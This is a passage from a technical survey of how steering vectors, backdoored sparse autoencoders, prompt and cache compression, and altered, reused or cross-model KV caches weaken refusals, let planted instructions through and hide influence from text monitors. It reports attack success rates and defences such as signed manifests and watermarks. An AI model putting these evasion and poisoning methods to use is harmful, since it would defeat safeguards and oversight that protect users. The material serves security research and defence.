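In the worst case for Llama 8B, the original vector raised the attack success rate to 51.2%, while the highest rate with repaired vectors was 8.3%. Three of the six attacks were not used in training, and the repair worked against those too.

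On average, the repaired vectors changed the intended traits 105% as much as the originals in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama 8B and 88% in Qwen 14B. The repair also slightly increased unnecessary refusals. On harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous, the refusal rate was at most 4.2 points higher than with the original vectors and at most 3.2 points higher than in the unsteered model.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety comes from a part of the vector that is largely separable from its intended effect. The results show that developers can avoid most of this loss, but they are weaker evidence that the original vector contained a distinct harmful part, because subtracting a component can also add refusal. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (0, 1), so they do not overlap. If u = (−0.6, 0.8), the formula gives v* = (0.48, 0.36), which points partly towards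 refusal. Something similar may have happened in the two Qwen models, since they resisted attacks better with the repaired vectors than with no steering.

The two limits on training reduce this problem. When the researchers removed both in one test on Llama 8B, unnecessary refusals rose by 50 points and the model showed less of the trait than it did without steering.

The repair also assumes that the developer knows the vector needs fixing. Li and Kasneci did not design it for vectors that someone has deliberately tampered with, like those of Aidakhmetov and colleagues. A customer who receives only text cannot apply it.

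Xiong and colleagues tried the simpler precaution of including harmful requests in the data used to compute the vector, with encouraging early results. They also recommend attacking the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector or its strength changes. The same advice makes sense for an evaluator who steers a model to make a test more realistic, because the vector might change how readily the model refuses.

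### Harmful answers that remain readable

Steering hides why a model complied, but a text monitor can often still recognise the harmful answer. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, provide a clear example. A masked diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers adapted the method of Arditi and colleagues to three such models and sent each one 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, a classifier that reads text, then judged whether the answers were safe:

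| Model | Rated safe, unsteered | Rated safe, steered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 99% | 16% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 100% | 19% |
| MMaDA 8B | 50% | 25% |

An operator who ran this classifier on the steered LLaDA 8B's answers would have flagged 84 out of 100 without knowing about the steering. A vector computed from English prompts also worked on Chinese prompts, reducing the share of answers rated safe from 99% to 31%. The vector had no measurable effect on an ordinary Llama 3 model, so an attacker cannot assume that the same vector will work on every kind of model.

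These figures cannot measure how much harm a text monitor would miss, because the same classifier is both the monitor and the test for harm. If Llama Guard 2 mistook a harmful answer for a safe one, the table counts it as safe. Most of the other studies of steering and refusals also rely on automatic judges that read text. These studies are good evidence that much of the harm is visible in the text, but their judges could easily miss subtle effects such as a slight bias in recommendations.

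### Sparse autoencoders as carriers

An attacker may not need to supply a steering vector as such. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates an activation into a list of features, most of them zero, and back again:

z = E(h), ĥ = D(z)

In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder E computes the features z from the activation h, and the decoder D uses them to build an approximate copy, ĥ. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to interpret models because a feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They can also steer a model by increasing a feature before decoding. ĥ then replaces h inside the model, so every later layer depends on the decoder's output. This carries some risk even if nobody has tampered with the autoencoder. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering with harmless features weakened refusals about as much as steering with random directions did.

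In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who publishes a tampered sparse autoencoder for a popular model. The victim controls the prompt, the model and the software that runs it, but loads the attacker's file. The researchers altered only the decoder, so for any given activation the tampered version produces exactly the same features as the original. Someone who inspects only the features would find nothing wrong.

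They tested the attack on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using a harmless line of code that prints a greeting. The attack succeeded if the model added this line to a program when nobody had asked for it. The success rate depended on where in the model the autoencoder was inserted:

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.2% | 92.4% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66.9% | 87.8% | 95.0% |
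| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 88.1% | 97.8% |

The line never appeared with the original autoencoders or without an autoencoder. Ahlers and colleagues also trained versions that respond to a cue in the prompt, which makes them backdoors with a written trigger.

The tampering was hard to detect from programming ability. Compared with the original autoencoders, the tampered ones typically lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.4 percentage points in Gemma and 0.4 in Qwen. The Llama test is less realistic because few people would use that model for programming even with the original autoencoder, which reduced the share of tasks solved from 67.6% to a median of 20.1%.

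In standard quality checks, tampering with the autoencoder raised the error in reconstructing activations by at most 4.2%. The score for how well the model predicts text with the autoencoder in place barely changed for Gemma and Llama but fell from 76.8% to 60.5% in one Qwen test. A user who had the original file could notice that drop, but someone with only the tampered file would have less reason to be suspicious, since some of the original Qwen autoencoders scored much lower than 60%.

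A reviewer would probably notice the greeting in the finished program. A small security flaw would be harder to spot, but the experiments did not test one. This report counts a sparse autoencoder, like an adapter, as part of the running weights, not as an injected state. An auditor who compared only the language model with its official release would still find no difference, because the backdoor is in a separate file that the user loaded to study or steer the model.

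## Compressed prompts that weaken refusal

Compressing a prompt can weaken refusals as a side effect, just as harmless steering vectors can. Operators usually compress prompts without intending to change the model's behaviour, but a model that refuses a harmful request as text may answer the same request when it is compressed into a few vectors.

### How an encoder shortens a text

One approach makes the model do its own compression. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, place a special gist token after an instruction and prevent later tokens from attending to the instruction itself. The later tokens can still attend to the gist token, so training pushes whatever they need into its keys and values. The aim is for the model to answer as it would with the full instruction, which amounts to minimising

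average over instructions t and inputs x of KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ p(y | G(t), x) )

where G(t) stands for the gist token's keys and values. Nothing in this objective requires the model to be able to restore the instruction's wording.

A single gist token replaced handwritten instructions that averaged 26 tokens. When human raters compared the answers with those of an uncompressed model, the compressed version had a win rate of 52.3% with LLaMA-7B and 40.6% with the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, where 50% means equal quality. Compression lost some details, as when one model answered "Culture" after being asked to pick a news category from a list that included "Arts & Culture". Mu and colleagues advise developers to check before deployment that such losses are acceptable, especially in unusual cases.

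Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe the in-context autoencoder, or ICAE, in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*. They trained a separate encoder, built from a copy of the answering model and an adapter, and left the answering model unchanged. The encoder reads up to 512 tokens of text followed by 128 special tokens. Its outputs at those 128 positions, called memory slots, then replace the text at the answering model's input.

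Let C be the text, M its memory slots and C′ the passage that comes next in the original document. In the notation of *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (2025), the encoder's two pretraining losses are

L_AE = −log P(C | M)

L_LM = −log P(C′ | M)

L_AE is low when the model can restore the text from the slots, and L_LM is low when it can continue the text from them. After pretraining, the model could restore passages of up to about 300 tokens almost perfectly. Errors in a longer passage included small paraphrases, such as "large pretrained models" for "large pretrained language models". Ge and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder on compressed passages paired with written questions and good answers.

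ICAE always produces the same number of vectors, while *ARC-Encoder* (Pilchen, Grave and Perez, 2025) produces more for longer texts. Its last attention layer averages the queries within each group of four or eight neighbouring tokens, which gives one vector per group. A small network converts these vectors to the width of the answering model, which stays frozen. Pretraining alternates between restoring a text and continuing it.

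Training on reconstruction alone gave an average score of 37.5 on six benchmarks, compared with 41.6 when reconstruction made up a fifth of pretraining. Pilchen and colleagues observed that the model tended to repeat the whole text instead of extracting the relevant information. Vectors can therefore contain nearly everything in a text and still be poor input for another task.

Cache compression saves memory by deleting some entries from the KV cache after the model has processed the text as usual. A rule selects the entries to delete, often those that have received little attention. The remaining keys and values are unchanged, and they may retain some information from the deleted tokens because attention mixed it in before the deletion.

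| Method | What makes the short version | What the model then uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gist tokens | The model itself, trained to answer as it would with the full instruction | Keys and values of one or a few special tokens |
| ICAE | An adapted copy of the model, trained to restore and continue text, then to support answers | A fixed number of vectors at the input |
| ARC | A smaller model, trained to restore and continue text, then fine-tuned for tasks | One input vector for every four or eight tokens |
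| Cache compression | A rule that selects entries, usually without training | Some of the original keys and values |

### Refusals when the whole request is compressed

In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) compressed the user's entire request into vectors, so the model received none of the words. They used language models to write 312 safe and 312 harmful prompts, including 140 pairs with similar subjects but different intent, such as a question about how police detect fraud and a request for help committing it. They used half the prompts to develop a repair and measured refusals on the other half, which included about 156 harmful prompts. They also tested two public sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

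| Model and compressor | Harmful requests refused, own set | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% → 10.9% | 57.5% → 16.5% | 62.7% → 20.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% → 9.0% | 28.5% → 23.5% | 42.9% → 31.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | 97.4% → 85.9% | 99.0% → 77.0% | 99.6% → 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 96.2% → 36.5% | 84.0% → 47.5% | 93.5% → 70.2% |

Refusals fell in all twelve comparisons, but by very different amounts. On the researchers' own prompts, the refusal rate fell by about 60 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and by less than 12 for Llama 2. No model was tested with both compressors, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the model and how much from the compressor.

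The figures count refusals, not harmful answers. In one example, Llama 3.1 declined to explain blackmail when it read the request as text, but listed general strategies when it received the compressed version. Nguyen and Lin do not report how many answers were this relevant or how useful they were. In the soft-prompt experiments described earlier, many answers without a refusal phrase were harmless, and the same could be true here.

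### Why a good reconstruction may not trigger a refusal

To look for a cause inside the model, Nguyen and Lin trained a linear probe at each layer to predict from the activations whether the model would refuse an uncompressed prompt. The probe's weights define a refusal direction, and its score measures how far the activation at the prompt's last token points along that direction. For harmful prompts that Llama 2 and Mistral v0.2 refused as text, the average score was positive at every layer. After ICAE compression, it became negative, close to the scores of prompts that the models answered.

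This fits the results for Mistral, which stopped refusing most harmful prompts. It fits Llama 2 less well, because Llama 2 still refused 85.9% of compressed harmful prompts despite a similar fall in the score. Llama 2 may refuse compressed prompts through another direction, or a probe trained on ordinary text may be unreliable on compressed input. The researchers did not run the probe on ARC, which caused the largest loss.

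Training the encoder on reconstruction alone would not protect refusals. Suppose a compressed request is a vector with two entries. The model uses only the first entry to restore the text, and refuses if the second is above 1. The vectors (3, 2) and (3, 0) then restore the same harmful request perfectly, but only (3, 2) leads to a refusal. The reconstruction loss L_AE is equally low for both, so minimising it does not favour the vector that preserves the refusal.

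Both encoders learned to continue text as well as reconstruct it, and ICAE's training included an instruction stage, so Nguyen and Lin's description of them as trained purely for reconstruction is not quite accurate. Nguyen and Lin also fine-tuned the ARC encoders on instructions and dialogue to work with chat models. If nearly all of those examples ended in a helpful answer, the encoder may have learned to produce vectors that encourage answering. Training the same encoder on data with many refusals would help to distinguish this explanation from theirs.

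The gist-token objective compares answers directly, so in principle it would penalise a lost refusal. However, it averages over the training instructions, so if few of them are harmful, a model could lose most of its refusals with little effect on the average. Nguyen and Lin did not test gist tokens.

### Memory Steering

Memory Steering, Nguyen and Lin's proposed repair, changes ICAE's memory slots before the model reads them. To find a steering direction, they compress each training prompt twice, once as written and once with an added remark that it violates the AI's safety guidelines. For each slot k, the average difference is

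Δ_k = mean(m_k, with the remark) − mean(m_k, without it)

where m_k is the vector in that slot. The method then changes each slot to

m_k′ = m_k + α p_k Δ_k

As in ordinary steering, α sets the strength, and p_k is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the slot contains unsafe intent. With α = 2, a slot rated 0.9 moves by 1.8Δ_k, while one rated 0.02 moves by 0.04Δ_k.

| Harmful requests refused | As text | Compressed | Compressed, α = 1 | Compressed, α = 2 |
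|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.2, AdvBench | 62.7% | 20.4% | 67.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral v0.2, HarmBench | 57.5% | 16.5% | 39.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2, AdvBench | 99.6% | 91.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2, HarmBench | 99.0% | 77.0% | 94.0% | 97.5% |

At the higher strength, refusals returned to about the uncompressed level or above it. Refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero with the classifier but rose substantially without it, especially in Llama 2.

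The repair had little effect on the quality of answers to safe prompts. For Mistral at α = 2, the judge preferred the steered answer 31 times and the unsteered one 27 times, and rated the other 98 comparisons as ties. Both answers came from compressed prompts, so this does not show that they were as good as answers to the uncompressed prompts.

Memory Steering adds the effect of a remark about safety guidelines, which is not necessarily what compression removed. This may be why Mistral refused more AdvBench requests with the repaired prompt than with the prompt as text. The method also depends on a classifier trained on a few hundred prompts, which the researchers did not test against someone trying to mislead it. It needs a fixed number of slots, so it does not work with ARC.

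Leaving the user's request as text avoids this problem, and most compression systems already do so. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned ICAE with written questions about compressed passages, and Pilchen and colleagues compress documents but not the questions about them. Nguyen and Lin acknowledge that compressing the whole request is a stress test, meant to represent systems in which earlier software passes on only the compressed version.

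A recent large-scale system is mostly consistent with this practice. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder and answering model together on nearly 400 billion tokens. They kept instructions as text in their long-context tests, though some training examples had compressed prompts. It remains untested whether these systems handle harmful instructions inside a compressed document as safely as they would in text.

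### When the cache loses instructions

Operators have good reason to compress the cache of a system prompt because they reuse it for many requests. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of deleting cache entries on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. When a prompt contained several instructions, the models stopped following some of them much sooner than others as compression increased.

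In one experiment, the system prompt began with a rule to keep its contents confidential, followed by instructions for the task. The user asked the model to repeat its instructions. As the researchers deleted more of the cache, the models revealed more of the system prompt but generally still followed the task instructions well. An operator who tested only the task might not notice the leaks. Under very heavy compression the models leaked less, because they had lost the text they would have revealed.

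The main cause was uneven deletion. One method keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so it deletes more of an early confidentiality rule than of the instructions that follow. Reversing their order changed which instruction suffered, though not symmetrically. Chen and colleagues propose keeping the same share of each instruction:

b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

Here n is the number of tokens in instruction X or Y, and b is the number kept. If an operator keeps half the cache, that means keeping 30 tokens of a 60-token rule and 70 tokens of a 140-token task description. Another remedy is to mark the essential words of the rule as undeletable. When the researchers deleted 40% to 70% of the cache, both remedies improved a combined score for following the task and keeping the prompt confidential. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 0.22, where 1 would be perfect improvement on both.

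Deleting entries can also reduce refusals. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with a compression method that, past a certain point in the model, kept a quarter of the tokens. The test used an automated attack that adds text to harmful requests. Compression raised the average attack success rate from 44.0% to 50.6% when Llama itself generated the attacks, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when a Mistral model did.

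Ni and Lao argue that the added text attracts attention, so the compression rule keeps it and deletes parts of the harmful request. Later layers then have too little evidence of harm to trigger a refusal. But a model that has lost much of the request may also be unable to fulfil it. RobustKV, an earlier defence they mention, deletes tokens with low attention for this reason. Since Ni and Lao measure success by the absence of refusal phrases, their figures may include answers that have little to do with the harmful request.

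AnchorKV changes the rule for choosing which tokens to keep:

score = a − λ ā h

In this formula, a is the token's usual importance, ā is the average importance, h measures how strongly the token's key resembles the keys of harmful prompts, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers exempt the first few tokens and the most important 30% from the penalty. In one run, the best penalty reduced attack success from 68% to 13%. It also lowered the average score on a set of long-document tasks by 1.07 points, in addition to the 1.59 points already lost to compression.

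This remedy is hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. It makes the rule more likely to delete tokens associated with harm, which should leave even less evidence for a refusal. Very large penalties did raise attack success, to 78%, but moderate ones greatly reduced it. The method may work partly by removing the harmful request. Judging the content of the answers, instead of searching for refusal phrases, would help test this. The experiment also covered only one target model, and the harmful prompts used to build and test the method came from the same collection.

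According to Li and colleagues, widely used servers such as vLLM have not yet generally adopted cache deletion, partly because many deletion methods do not fit the way these servers store caches. Encoders that produce input vectors are easier to add, so their effects on refusals may matter sooner.

### What a monitor can read

Compression hides nothing from a text monitor that receives the original request, so an input classifier could still block the plain harmful requests in Nguyen and Lin's tests. But a record that doesn't mention the compression would be misleading, because a reviewer who ran the same text without compression might get a refusal and be unable to explain the original answer.

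A compressed prompt counts as an injected state only if the log omits its source text, or if a client sends vectors that don't match the logged text. The host can rule out a mismatch by doing the compression itself, or by recomputing the vectors from the logged text and comparing them with the ones it received.

A reconstruction of a compressed prompt is an imperfect substitute for the original. In *When Less is More* (2026), larger encoders often restored more of the wording but less of the meaning. With one vector for every four tokens, a 90-billion-parameter Llama encoder scored 0.97 for overlap with the original text, compared with 0.90 for a three-billion-parameter one. But accuracy was lower with the large encoder, both on questions about facts that contradicted common knowledge (71% compared with 83%) and on questions about details such as who did what to whom (64% compared with 82%).

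The errors included changing a white strawberry to a red one and "Alice hit Bob" to "Bob hit Alice". A monitor reading the reconstruction could therefore judge fluent text that differs from the request in an important detail. Gibberish is even harder to restore. Ge and colleagues found that ICAE scored 99.3 out of 100 for restoring normal text but 0.2 for random tokens, so the reconstruction would probably garble a gibberish string that an attacker added to a request.

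When the original prompt is gone, a separate text classifier can still flag a harmful request if a reconstruction restores it correctly, even though the same vectors did not make the answering model refuse. With neither the original nor a reconstruction, the monitor may detect dangerous instructions in the answer, but it cannot determine whether a harmless-looking answer followed the user's request or the operator's rules.

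Keeping the source text would solve much of this problem. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, recommend applying safety policies to the original text, the items extracted from it, the compressed version and the reconstruction. They also propose keeping the source passage for every safety-critical item. Their framework compresses conversations into structured text rather than vectors, and they tested it only in a small diagnostic study, but the same rule could apply to vectors.

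Storage is not a serious obstacle. One of Ge and colleagues' examples has 2,572 characters, or about 2.6 kilobytes of text. Its 128 memory slots contain 4,096 numbers each, which take up about a megabyte in total at two bytes per number. Pilchen and colleagues compressed their vectors much further, storing English Wikipedia in 80 gibibytes with little loss of performance, though the plain text takes about 24.

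Some systems need the source text anyway. Li and colleagues' model can call a tool that returns the original wording of a compressed passage. They also compress the model's own reasoning, replacing each block of 512 tokens with 32 vectors. The model solved 90.5% of 5,000 mathematics problems this way, compared with 92.5% without compression. An operator can log the reasoning before the software compresses it, so a monitor can read every word. However, the model continues from the compressed version, which may have lost some details.

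A rule requiring hosts to keep the original text would not help when a client compresses sensitive data before sending it, because the host never receives that text. The rule also would not restore a model's refusals. To restore them, a developer has to test refusals with compression switched on, and either repair the compressed version or leave requests and safety instructions as text.

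## Stored caches that are altered or passed between models

Shortening a prompt or a cache can remove information that a model needs in order to refuse. A complete cache can also change a model's behaviour if someone has altered it or if it comes from another conversation or a different model.

### Why servers keep caches, and what they contain

Servers keep KV caches so that they don't have to process the same text twice. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that do this. Usually, a cache is reused only when the new request begins with exactly the same tokens as the cached text. The stored keys and values are then the ones the model would have computed anyway, so loading them does not change the answer.

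Exact matches are rare. Two employees may both ask about the company handbook, but one may put an email before it in the request. Newer systems therefore reuse a passage's cache wherever the passage appears in a request, which engineers call position-independent reuse.

The difficulty is that, after the first layer, a passage's keys and values also depend on the text before it. Suppose one entry of a value vector at the end of the handbook is

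v = 1 + 0.5u

where u comes from a word in the preceding text. If u is 0, the entry is 1, and if u is 4, it is 3. The server looks up caches by their text, so it treats the two as interchangeable. In measurements by Zhang and colleagues, a change in the preceding text altered a passage's keys by about 50% and its values by about 25%. Random noise of about 20% was enough to change the model's output.

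A cache can therefore carry the influence of text that the current conversation does not contain. The three threats differ in what an attacker has to control:

| Threat | What the attacker controls | What the affected transcript lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An altered cache | The storage, the connection, or an agent that sends caches | The alteration |
| A reused cache | Only the attacker's own requests to a shared server | The text that came before the passage when the server computed its cache |
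| A cache from another model | A web page, a request or the other model | The way the other model processed the text |

### Altering a cache

Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, tested an attack they named History Swapping. The attacker can write to the cache, in storage or while it travels between machines, but cannot change the prompt or the weights. The researchers asked four Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, for a technical explanation of espresso extraction. Partway through the answer, they replaced part of the cache with cached data from a prompt about the life of a star.

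The answer clearly moved to the new topic in 64 of 324 configurations, or about 20%. The largest model was no more resistant than the smallest, changing topic in 17 of its 81 runs compared with 15. Some answers stayed on the new topic, stars, to the end, while others returned to coffee. In one run, the model wrote about coffee for roughly 800 more tokens before changing topic. Other runs broke down into repetition. One answer switched to stars immediately but still ended with a table of coffee variables, presumably because part of the original cache was intact.

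All 64 shifts came from the most extensive kind of overwrite, so an attacker who used only that kind could expect a success rate above 20%. But the experiment used only one prompt and one replacement topic, and any reader would notice an essay on espresso that turns to black holes. Ganesh and colleagues show that the cause of a change in behaviour can be absent from the prompt, but they did not test a subtle change.

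Write access is easier to imagine when agents send caches to each other. In most multi-agent systems, agents exchange written messages, which the receiving agent has to process from the beginning. In latent communication, an agent sends its internal vectors instead, often the full cache. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) built such a system with Qwen3-4B. Several specialist agents each received part of the evidence for a question and sent a coordinator a short written statement along with their cache.

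On 7,405 questions from a public set, the coordinator gave exactly the right answer 45.0% of the time with caches and 24.4% with text alone. On a harder set of 65 problems, the rates were 33.8% and 23.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The caches took up about 279 megabytes for each of the harder problems.

Brito and Baquero then corrupted one specialist's cache and left its written statement unchanged. Accuracy on the 65 problems fell from 32.3% to zero. A text monitor that screened the specialists' statements restored accuracy only to about 15%, because it could discard a specialist whose statement looked wrong but could not examine the cache. A simple check on the size of the numbers in the cache rejected the crudely corrupted cache in all 65 cases and rejected no honest ones. When the attacker had the coordinator's weights and took the check into account, the check rejected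 none of the corrupted caches, and accuracy fell to 7.7%.

### Proving where a cache came from

Brito and Baquero's main defence does not try to recognise a bad cache. The sender writes a manifest that lists its identity, the session, the model, its written statement and a digest, which is a short fingerprint of the cache's contents. It then computes a code from the manifest and a secret key:

tag = HMAC(key, manifest)

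The receiver, which has the same key, recomputes the digest and the tag and rejects the cache if either differs. Changing even one number in the cache changes the digest, and an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid tag for the new digest.

In a replay of earlier runs, the check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The replay used recorded descriptions of the caches because the researchers had not stored their full contents, but in separate tests on real caches the check also detected a change to a single value. These counts mainly confirm that the software works. The reason to trust the method is its cryptography, which engineers have long used for ordinary files and messages.

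When the check fails, the coordinator can discard that specialist's cache and continue with the others. This gave 33.8% accuracy on the 65 problems, about the same as with no attack.

A valid tag proves that a holder of the key sent this cache and that nobody changed it in transit. It is not evidence that the sender computed the cache honestly. A specialist under an attacker's control can compute a malicious cache and sign it correctly, and the attacks that reduced accuracy to zero would pass the check if they happened before signing.

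Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the evidence of origin into the cache itself, as a watermark. The sender adds a faint pattern to some of the keys and values:

V′ = V + ασ

Each entry of σ is +1 or −1, in an order that only someone with the secret key can reproduce, and α is small. To check the cache, the receiver multiplies each entry by its expected sign and averages the results. For example, if the original values are (2, 3, 1, 0), the signs are (+, −, +, −) and α is 0.1, the marked values are (2.1, 2.9, 1.1, −0.1). The mark raises the signed average from 0 to 0.1. Over thousands of entries, the signed original values mostly cancel, leaving an average close to α.

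The watermark identified senders reliably. The pass mark was 0.01, and in 1,500 transfers between agents the right key always scored at least 0.291, while wrong keys never scored above 0.007. The watermark had no clear effect on accuracy. Tying the key to the user's question stopped 499 of 500 attempts to pass off an old cache as a new one.

Beheshti and Xu describe the watermark as fragile, meaning that harmful tampering should destroy it, but their results do not support this for the overall check. The 100% detection rate they report under every attack is for detecting the watermark, which is the condition for accepting a cache. The altered caches all scored above the pass mark, so the receiver would have accepted them.

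A stricter pass mark would not solve the problem, because a harmless change can lower the score more than an attack does. One attack reduced the agents' accuracy on mathematics problems from 92.4% to 1.4%, yet the altered caches averaged a score of 0.302, compared with 0.307 for untouched ones. Storing the cache at lower precision did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered the score to 0.296.

The method did locate tampering when the researchers compared each layer's score with the score from an unaltered copy. Averaged over 500 problems, the comparison identified all 17 altered layers and none of the 19 others. A receiver normally has no unaltered copy, and if it did, it could compare the two caches directly. Beheshti and Xu suggest using typical scores as a reference instead, but they did not test this on individual caches.

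The watermark's advantage over a manifest that covers a single transfer is that the first agent's mark should still be there several steps later, because each agent extends the cache it receives. If an agent discards its input and invents a new cache, the earlier marks disappear. When the second of four agents did this, the software found the first agent's mark in only 3 of 500 cases, compared with all 500 normally. But an agent that keeps its input, adds a valid mark and writes biased content would go unnoticed. The scheme also requires all agents to have the same architecture, and deleting cache entries to save memory can cause false alarms.

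### Reusing a cache shaped by someone else's text

Manifests and watermarks do not help when the server's own model computed the cache and nobody has altered it since. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who is an ordinary customer of a shared server with position-independent reuse. The attacker sends a request that places their own text before a widely used passage, such as a company's FAQ, and the server stores the passage's cache. When another customer's request includes the same passage, the server may load that cache, and the attacker's text then influences the answer without appearing in that customer's request.

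The researchers tested this with factual and medical questions, where the attacker tried to produce a particular wrong answer. Attackers with a copy of the model's weights succeeded 94% of the time on average. Attackers who had to prepare the text on a different model got the chosen answer in 9% to 46% of cases, depending on the model under attack. They changed the answer in some way in 62% to 97% of cases, so an attack could do damage even when it didn't produce the chosen answer. Ordinary misleading text worked 23.5% of the time in one test, which suggests that one customer's false document could affect another's answers even if nobody intended it.

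Developers of these systems already knew that cache reuse lowers accuracy, so they recompute a fraction of the reused tokens, but this does not remove the attack. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 73% of the time without reuse and 58% with it. Recomputing 30% of the reused tokens brought accuracy back to between 69% and 72%, but the attack still succeeded in 65% to 73% of cases. An operator who measured only accuracy would therefore think the problem was nearly solved.

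Reusing only exact prefixes prevents the attack, because any text that influenced the cache must then also be in the new request. Keeping a separate store for each customer would stop the attack from spreading between customers, though a customer's own documents could still contaminate each other. Both remedies reduce the savings from caching.

Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, found a similar problem in systems that save a model's past reasoning to help with later questions. Such a system may discard the early reasoning and keep only the final response with its cache. But the model computed that cache with the early reasoning in context, so the discarded text still influences the cache.

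In the study, the attacker only chatted with the system and decided which responses to save. When a later user asked the same question, the attacker's chosen result appeared in 40% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and task. For related questions, it appeared in 16% to 46% of cases. A classifier for planted instructions flagged only 1% of the saved responses.

Part of this effect came from visible text. The saved response contained the attacker's answer in plain text, and a classifier for planted instructions is not designed to detect wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues separated this influence from that of the discarded early reasoning by computing the cache of the same response with and without that reasoning. The attack worked better with the reasoning for every model and task, which shows that the discarded text contributed. They tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters.

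They recommend that a monitor inspect all the text behind a cache before the system saves it. Alternatively, the system could recompute the cache from the saved response alone, as they did in their control, to remove the influence of anything it has discarded. A monitor could then read all the text behind the cache, but the system would lose any useful information from the early reasoning.

This kind of blind spot exists partly because the host logs the attacker's text under a different conversation. If the host also recorded which stored cache each answer used and what text had produced that cache, an investigator could trace the influence back to its source. The customer still couldn't do so, because they have only one transcript.

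### When one model reads and another answers

A cache normally works only in the model that computed it. Another model may have a different number of layers, and even if the dimensions match, its vectors have different meanings. Researchers have recently trained mappers that translate one model's cache into a form another model can use. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this translation affects safety.

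Imagine a coding assistant that has to fix a bug described on a web page. A large model runs the assistant, and its developer has trained it carefully to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions hidden in web pages. To save money, the large model delegates the reading to a small one. The small model, called the source, processes the task and the page and fills its own cache. The mapper converts this cache, and the large model, called the target, writes the answer from the result. In symbols, the target normally uses

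C_T(x)

which is the cache it computes from the text x. After a transfer it uses

M(C_S(x))

where C_S(x) is the source's cache and M is the mapper. The target processes only the last token of the prompt itself.

To train the mapper, a developer runs both models on the same texts and adjusts M until its output is close to the target's own cache. According to Baser and colleagues, NVIDIA's mapper preserves 73% to 98% of the target's accuracy and makes prompt processing 2.7 to 25 times faster. This training rewards general similarity, so a mapper can score well yet lose the difference between following an instruction and ignoring it, if that difference takes up a small part of the cache.

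The researchers used Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to ignore instructions inside documents. They added a harmless instruction to print "Hacked!", in eight variations, to the documents in 208 tasks. A second test used 3,000 paragraphs with more varied planted tasks, including requests for code and harmful questions. The source model was Llama 3.2 3B, which had not been trained to ignore instructions inside documents.

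| Which model read the text | Followed the "Hacked!" instruction | Carried out other planted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The hardened model itself | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, through four mappers trained on web text | 26.2% to 29.7% | 6.7% to 12.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, through four mappers trained on chats | 1.9% to 44.2% | 10.6% to 20.1% |
| The unhardened Llama 3.1 8B, with no mapper | 31.9% | 19.7% |

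The highest rate, 44.2%, exceeds the 34.7% rate at which the unhardened Llama 3.1 followed the instruction when it did the reading itself. With the mapper that produced the lowest rate, 1.9%, the target often refused the whole task, so that rate is not a sign of resistance.

The last row is the most informative because that test involved no mapping error. Meta-SecAlign has the same architecture as the Llama model it came from, so it can use that model's cache directly. The hardened model scored as well as usual on general knowledge and almost as well on arithmetic, but it still followed the planted instruction nearly as often as a model with no protection. A better mapper is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

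This is probably because the hardening mostly changed how the model reads. Suppose, as a simplification, that one entry in a token's value vector is 1 if the text is an instruction to follow and 0 if it is not. An ordinary model writes 1 for an instruction anywhere, but the hardened model has learned to write 0 for instructions inside a document. When answering, both models follow whatever has a 1. If the ordinary model reads the document and the hardened model answers, the planted instruction has a 1, so the hardened model follows it. The hardened model's own weights would have written a 0, but they never processed the document.

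Two design changes remain untested. A developer could train the target to resist planted instructions both while it reads and while it answers. The target could also process the user's instructions itself and receive only the document as a transferred cache, but Baser and colleagues doubt this would help because the cache would still reflect how the other model read the document.

The web page is ordinary text, so a text monitor could flag the planted instruction if the host records everything the small model read and passes it on, but not if the monitor receives only the large model's conversation. Even with a complete text log, an investigator who re-ran it on the hardened model would be misled, because that model would nearly always ignore the instruction. Reproducing the behaviour requires the source model and the mapper as well as the log.

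### Refusals after a transfer

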